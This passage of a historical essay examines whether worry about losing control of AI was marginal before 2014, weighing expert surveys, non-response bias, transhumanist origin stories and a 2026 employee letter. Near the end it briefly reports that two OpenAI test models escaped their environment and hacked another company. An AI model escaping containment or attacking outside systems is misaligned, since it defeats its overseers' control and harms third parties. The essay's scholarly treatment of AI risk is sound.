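Several researchers were not worried. Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist, expected smart systems to make transport, manufacturing and homes safer and more efficient, and wrote, "I have no fears in this regard". Stephen Muggleton, a machine learning researcher, thought the fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films". That may explain why the public was afraid, but it does not address whether the fear was justified. He also thought humanity needed all the intelligence it could engineer to deal with other long-term threats.

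Tom Dietterich, another machine-learning researcher, doubted that there would be a market for autonomous systems that act on the same time scale as people. He could imagine machines that integrated all the world's information to advise human decision makers but had very limited permission to act on their own. He thought the chief danger might be that such a machine would act by manipulating people, but he doubted this would happen because it would require several machines with different owners to collude.

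Dietterich rejected the concern on its merits. He had noticed roughly the hazard in McCarthy's reward-button example and judged it improbable. His argument is weakest in its claim about collusion, which he did not explain, because a single system that advised a great many people might not need partners.

Other researchers were more concerned. Russell wrote that AI would be harder to manage than engineered biological systems because intelligence is so general, and told his field, "It is time to grow up." Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, called recent successes such as self-driving cars "both exciting and somewhat concerning". C. D. Spyropoulos doubted that digital machines could combine the many abilities people have. He thought biological computers might, but he could not imagine how anyone would control them, and added, "It rather frightens me."

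One anonymous respondent wrote that researchers "should first find some hints about being on the right direction" instead of worrying about how such machines could affect humanity. McCarthy had taken much the same position in 1972.

The comments also make the outcome figures harder to interpret. David Davenport thought that, unless humanity destroyed itself first, superior machines would more likely than not replace it, and he called this "probably a good thing". If he rated the outcome the same way in the survey, his prediction that people would lose control entirely was counted in the averages as a good outcome. Bill Hibbard thought the main problem was a small group using AI to dominate everyone else, not machines wiping humanity out. Any probability he gave to a bad outcome would mostly have concerned what people do with AI.

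Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from reward, objected that there is no single "impact on humanity", because people disagree about what is good and bad. He also asked what respondents were supposed to compare the outcome with. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply less to existential catastrophe than to the other four options, because most people agree that extinction is bad, though Davenport's comment shows that not everyone does.

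Another respondent recommended an answer by the computer scientist Peter Gács, probably from Kruel's interviews. Gács expected machines to outperform people, but never in direct competition, so nobody would ever have to acknowledge defeat. People would always decide that whatever the machines had taken over was not worthy of humans. His answer is hard to place in any one of the five boxes.

### The people who did not reply

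Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought such machines unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would be less inclined to answer. This would produce non-response bias, the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

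The invitation may have put off others who agreed with him. Müller and Bostrom kept loaded terms out of the questions, but they told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. However, they also asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided.

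One can work out how much the silence of the most-cited authors might matter. Twenty-nine of the 100 replied, and they gave existential catastrophe 8% on average, so their answers add up to 29 × 8 = 232 percentage points. The mean for all 100 depends on what the other 71 would have said:

- If every one of them had said zero, the total would still be 232, and the mean for the hundred would be about 2.3%.
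- If they had averaged 4%, half as much as the people who replied, the mean would be about 5.2%.
- If every one of them had said 100%, the mean would be about 73%.

If the 29 answered sincerely, the mean for all hundred was at least about 2.3%, the lowest of these figures, however sceptical the others were. This would mean that the most-cited researchers in AI, taken together, gave the danger some weight.

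However, the bound isn't an estimate. The 71 people who didn't reply may have been busy or may never answer questionnaires, and they are unlikely to have all been certain that nothing could go wrong. The bound also doesn't show how many researchers took the danger seriously, because a few of the 29 respondents could have supplied the whole total. A claim about what "most researchers" thought requires a count of people, and 29 replies out of 100 can't establish a majority either way, even if all 29 agreed.

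Of the 250 Greek researchers, 26 replied, and they gave catastrophe a 6% chance on average. The same calculation therefore gives a lower bound of only 0.6% for the average across all 250. With so few replies, the other 224 could have held almost any opinion.

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 17 from the most-cited authors and 11 from the Thessaloniki conference, and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group had. The third expected it later than the Thessaloniki group's median but earlier than its mean.

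Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was very small. The published comparison covers only dates, so it does not show whether non-respondents were less worried. Of the 28 non-respondents who were pressed to reply, 25 still did not, and they probably included the people most scornful of the survey.

### Later surveys

Surveys since 2014 cannot show what researchers thought before then, but their designers have handled some of these problems better. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how good or bad the long-run results of high-level machine intelligence would be. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports that 355 people answered the question and nearly four times as many did not. The invitation offered payment and, as Grace remembered it, mentioned only "progress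 in the field". Recipients could not tell that the survey included a question about human extinction, so their views on extinction probably did not affect whether they agreed to take part. However, about a quarter of those who started the survey dropped out before reaching that question.

In the 2016 survey, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, meaning that at least half the respondents gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more. Scott Alexander misreported this in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, writing that 5% of the experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, which implies that the other 95% expected no such outcome.

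The median of 5% is hard to compare with the mean of 8% from the most-cited authors in 2013, so the two figures don't establish that little had changed. A few high answers can raise a mean without moving a median, and the two surveys covered different people. Oren Etzioni also surveyed 193 AAAI fellows in 2016, but he asked about dates, and Walsh found the form of his question difficult to compare with Müller and Bostrom's.

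AI Impacts has repeated its survey twice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues took part in 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the group's finding that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

Severin Field also ran his own survey, asking people how far they agreed with nine common opinions from earlier interviews with AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about a tenth of them from people who worked on AI safety. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A pollster who asked only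 about the second statement would have counted these people as dismissive.

Many of Field's respondents were also unfamiliar with the arguments. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's argument about the drives of advanced machines, or had heard only the term. They answered more than a decade after the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook described that argument.

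O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. This is not good evidence that the profession has always thought the danger unfounded, because a person's main worry doesn't show how probable they think a catastrophe is.

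A researcher's main worry about AI doesn't show how likely they think an existential catastrophe is. If a hundred researchers all gave AI an 8% chance of causing one and were certain it would flood the world with disinformation, they might all name disinformation as their main worry, because it is certain and already happening. None would then name existential risk, even though their mean estimate was 8%. Another researcher might give extinction only a 1% chance and still worry about it most, because so much would be lost.

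O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities mask the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. Their criticism is reasonable, since a researcher who has never thought about extinction will still enter a number if the form requires one. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist who answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, said he found it extremely hard to give informed answers that went "beyond mere guessing".

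An open question avoids that problem but records only each person's top worry. Someone who thinks the danger of machine takeover is imaginary and someone who ranks it a close second would both name something else. If the pollster in 1972 had asked the 67 computer scientists to name one worry about their field, takeover might also have scored close to zero.

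## Whether few proponents means a marginal idea

Fewer than twenty AI researchers are on record as raising the control concern before 2014, and their statements span more than fifty years. Several of the later researchers moved in transhumanist circles. One could naturally conclude that the idea was marginal in AI and belonged to people outside the field.

This conclusion rests on the apparent lack of lasting institutions as well as the small number of proponents. Academics readily start workshops, even on minor topics, yet in the four decades after Wiener's article nobody in AI seems to have set up a lasting group, journal or conference series on controlling very capable machines. The association Good wanted never formed, and Michie's working party lapsed.

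Transhumanists began the organised work on the problem. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about him. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that one of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian. So even Sandberg, the speaker who backed Russell in Beijing in 2013, came from that mailing list. Müller (2016) introduces *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* as the first edited volume on the subject, which grew out of the first conference on it, in 2012. If AI researchers had thought the problem important, one would expect some of them to have started such work sooner.

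That is a serious argument, but it combines a claim about how the field regarded the idea with a claim about where the idea came from.

### Accounts that trace AI safety to transhumanism

The best-known account of origins is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the community they criticise. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (which prioritises the far future). Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their argument that the seven share a lineage that goes back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to build AGI.

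Gebru and Torres treat the hope of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse as two forms of the same outlook. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres says the movement's optimists and its "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody.

This is mostly a theory about why people want to build AGI. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute introduces the paper by asking how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI". The method suits that question. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, journalism about its projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. But anyone who starts from a movement's leaders and works backwards will find the leaders' ancestors. McCarthy's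 letter about the reward button would be unlikely to turn up that way, so the method can't show that nobody in AI had the worry independently. (Jaiswal also reports their caveat that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views.)

Gebru's recollections are more direct evidence of how the field received the concern. She told the Truthdig audience that more than ten years earlier someone had explained to her why even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence should outweigh everything else, and she had thought it ridiculous. The people who worked on this "were fringe", she said, and many in the field laughed when Elon Musk compared AI to the devil. She was recalling this a decade later as a declared opponent, and Musk's remark dates from 2014. Still, many researchers plausibly first heard the control concern in this form, from people they found easy to avoid. If so, their laughter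 is better evidence of what they thought of the messengers and of reasoning from tiny probabilities than of what they thought of Wiener's argument, which involved neither.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton study the AI safety community, which they date from the early 2000s. They describe effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as "foundational" to the new field. They call the group an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their account of the community can be accurate without settling who first thought of the problem.

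The boldest version comes from Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, whose working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists moved from optimism about technology to stressing safety, while still promoting the same technologies, because admitting the dangers first protects a project from its critics. She can point to a 2002 document in which the transhumanist James Hughes urged his colleagues to concentrate on making new technologies safe if they wanted public and political support.

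The memo is good evidence that safety was useful to the movement, but it came too late to be the source of the concern. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the modern framing of the debate as a choice between friendly and hostile superintelligence to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky. Bostrom was also writing about existential risks by then. Gleiberman notes in a footnote that people have lately replaced "singularity" with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" to distance themselves from the early fringe. That may be why they like the phrase, but Good coined it and had published it by 1965.

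Sympathetic historians trace the idea to earlier and more famous thinkers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a chapter on the history of the subject, begins with Turing and Good. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a technical survey from researchers in China, dates concern about intelligent machines to Wiener's writing of 1950. These histories also call for some suspicion, because a young field has good reason to trace its origins to a famous mathematician rather than a mailing list. Citing Wiener in 2024 doesn't show that anyone learned of the problem from him. And when Burden and colleagues reach the 2000s, they mainly discuss Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

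So transhumanists supplied the organisations and much of the vocabulary. They did not supply the basic worry, which AI researchers had put in writing before there was an organised transhumanist movement to take it from. Whether the later organisations would have existed without Good and Wiener is harder to say. (The ancestry also doesn't bear on whether the worry is correct. People often compare these movements to a religion, and a reply to Torres in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers that wanting to improve the world together is perfectly natural and "not especially sinister".)

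### Famous names in leading journals

One argument that the idea was not marginal is that researchers raised it in *Science* and *Nature*, at AAAI and IJCAI conferences, and in three editions of the standard textbook. Although Good complained that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, these were among the best places for a scientist to make it.

The trouble with this list is the 21-year gap between Michie's article in 1973 and Weld and Etzioni's paper in 1994, which was about ordinary software. The list also doesn't amount to a debate, since most of the authors started afresh.

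The eminence of an idea's proponents doesn't make up for their small number. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and spent much of his later life promoting large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. His fame got the idea a hearing that an unknown chemist would not have had, but most doctors never adopted it. The famous names show that an AI researcher before 2014 could hold the control concern without being a crank, but not that many did.

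### Out of how many?

Both sides cite the number of proponents without saying what group they are comparing it with. To use invented numbers, if 15 of 5,000 AI researchers had written that people might lose control of very capable machines, they would be 0.3% of the field. But if only 100 of the 5,000 had ever written about AI's long-term effects, the same 15 would be 15% of that group.

Suppose also that 75 of the 100 wrote about jobs, privacy or war and never mentioned control, and ten wrote to dismiss the danger. Then 25 people took a position on control, and 15 of them, or 60%, were worried.

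| Denominator (invented) | Worried | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 researchers | 15 | 0.3% |
| 100 who wrote about long-term effects | 15 | 15% |
| 25 who took a position on control | 15 | 60% |

The 5,000 researchers are the right group for measuring how much attention the subject received. They would also be the right group for measuring belief if every researcher who stayed silent was unworried, but nobody knows whether that was so. The 25 who wrote about the subject are the right group for asking what people concluded once they had thought about it, but they chose to write, and worried people have more reason to write than unworried ones. The claim that "most AI researchers dismissed the danger" is true only if more than 2,500 dismissed it, whether or not they said so, and the record in this example contains ten dismissals.

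Whether 0.3% is small depends on the size of a typical specialism. If the 5,000 researchers were spread over 250 topics, the average topic would have 20 people, and 15 would look like a slightly small specialism. But people in a specialism usually work on it for years, whereas McCarthy gave the reward button two sentences. Counting pages or working hours may be fairer than counting people, and either measure would make the control concern look much smaller.

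The field was also far smaller when McCarthy and Michie wrote than it was in 2013, so two people were a larger share of it. Dividing the number of proponents from 1959 to 2013 by the field's size in 2013 therefore understates how common the concern was at the start.

### What "marginal" might mean

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "marginal". People call an idea marginal when few people hold it, when its proponents have low standing, when no institutions are devoted to it, or when the arguments for it are poor. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

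| Sense | Evidence that the idea was marginal | Evidence that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely held | A random sample, asked directly, in which almost nobody sees a real danger | A sample in which many give the danger some weight, even if they never wrote about it |
| Held by people of low standing | Proponents with no posts or reputation in AI; colleagues who lose theirs by agreeing | Proponents who run laboratories or societies and go on doing so |
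| Without institutions | No posts, grants, courses or regular meetings | Any of these, lasting more than a few years |
| Poorly argued | Vague terms, or objections that proponents cannot meet | Arguments that survive the best objections, whoever made them |

Nobody can say whether the concern was rarely held. The surveys reached too few people, and the one from 1972 points the other way.

The standing of the people who discussed loss of control changed over time. In 1972 they included a founder of the field and the head of a department. By 2003 the most visible proponents were Vinge and Kurzweil, whom the astronomer Martin Rees, quoted by Burden and colleagues, placed "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Müller, writing after Bostrom's book, thought the word "singularity" was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", with the notable exception of Chalmers's article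 and the debate around it. A researcher who agreed with Wiener in 2005 would have had to explain that he didn't mean the singularity. Reputations can also recover fairly quickly. Rees later helped to found a centre at Cambridge for studying existential risk, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2013.

The lack of institutions is the clearest case. The AI field had almost no lasting institutions for work on control, and the AAAI panel was a temporary study. But the same would be true if researchers had only postponed the problem.

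An idea can also be marginal in the sense that the arguments for it are poor. This sense matters most to anyone deciding what to believe, and the number of proponents is a worse guide to it than to the other senses. Burden and colleagues support the idea, but they call most of the thinking before 2000 "extremely speculative" and Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable. Shi and colleagues also describe the early worries as largely speculative, which they attribute to the lack of highly capable systems to study. Even in 2016, Müller wondered whether rigorous work was possible, since researchers were speculating with very little knowledge of their subject, and he feared that the results might look like theology.

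That verdict is fairer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Wiener's factory example, which doesn't depend on a forecast. Burden and colleagues support their point with Turing's admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but Turing was talking about whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous. Much of the early work was more undeveloped than wrong, and nobody had spent long enough on it to find out which parts would hold up.

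These weaknesses also reinforce one another. An idea without institutions gets little careful work, so its arguments stay thin. That makes respectable people reluctant to associate with it, which keeps anyone from founding an institution. We can't treat the low standing, the lack of posts and the thin arguments as independent evidence against the control concern, because each may have helped cause the others.

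### The letter of July 2026

By 2026 there were jobs and funding for work on the concern, and many people supported it openly. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They saw this risk because their companies might be close to automating AI research, a prospect similar to Good's machine that designs better machines. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace such development deliberately.

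One copy of the site lists 1,171 signatories, and the total later passed 1,200. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said the company had helped shape the wording. Minsky had put his 1984 warning in the afterword to a story.

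The number overstates agreement a little. The Decoder notes that signers didn't all share one view. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. The blogger thezvi, who welcomed the letter, observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The list is also not a sample of AI researchers, since company employees of any kind can sign, and nobody has counted those who saw the letter and declined. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*.

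None of this can show what researchers believed before 2014. Many of the signatories had not started work by then. Stephanie Chan wrote in a comment on the letter that she had worked in AI for a decade and that its speed had repeatedly surprised her. The signatories had also seen things that nobody had seen in 2013. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from their environment and hacked another company. If anything, the views of people who change their minds after such events are poor evidence of what their profession thought beforehand.

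The letter's 1,200 signatures don't even show why opinion changed, because at least two explanations predict a long list of names. One is that researchers saw capable machines and concluded that the concerns were justified. Torres would presumably offer another. The abstract of Torres's reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. On that view, the signatures measure how far an ideology has spread among people the movement helped to hire.

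Nor does later acceptance make earlier doubt unreasonable. Most geologists in the 1920s rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because he could not name a force strong enough to move continents. He was right that they move, and his critics still had a point. Whether it was reasonable to set aside the control concern in 1985 depends on the arguments and machines of 1985. (The signatories of 2026 could also be mistaken. A thousand people have been wrong before.)

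Later acceptance matters only in a limited way. The list of signatories makes it very hard to argue, as some sceptics implicitly did, that nobody who really understood the technology could worry about losing control of it. It also gives historians a reason to reread the old arguments more carefully than their first readers did.

Researchers can accept a subject as worth studying before they accept its conclusions, as they did with concerns about controlling AI. In 2015 AAAI's current and past presidents wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but in the same statement, which Müller quotes, they urged colleagues to help identify and study the risks.

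### The missing count

A systematic count of what AI researchers wrote would decide the matter, but none of the histories above rests on one. Such a count could use the IJCAI proceedings (from 1969), the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (from 1970) and the proceedings of AAAI's conference (from 1980).

A random sample of papers would be a poor way to measure how marginal the control concern was. If 0.3% of papers mentioned it, a sample of 1,000 would contain three that did, on average, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). It would make more sense to read all the pieces in which researchers had occasion to discuss the future, such as editorials, panel reports, book reviews and the addresses of AAAI's presidents. There were only a couple of dozen presidents before 2014, so one person could read the published addresses in a few weeks. If nearly all the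 addresses discussed AI's effects on society and none mentioned control, that would be much better evidence that the idea was marginal than any list of proponents.

The readers would need to search for the idea as well as the vocabulary, because McCarthy's reward-button passage contains neither "superintelligence" nor "singularity". Two people should independently classify each passage as a warning, a rejection, a postponement or a passing mention, and count the pieces that discussed long-term effects but not control. They should also record whom each author cites. References to Wiener and Good in work from the 1980s would support a continuous tradition inside AI. If citations appear only after 2000 and are mostly to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the transhumanist account correctly describes how the idea reached most of the profession, although it misidentifies who had the idea first.

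Published work would still leave out what researchers thought but didn't print. To find that, historians would need letters, referees' reports and rejected grant applications. Many rejected proposals on machine control would suggest that researchers had considered the idea and turned it down, whereas if nobody ever applied, that would suggest they had hardly considered it.
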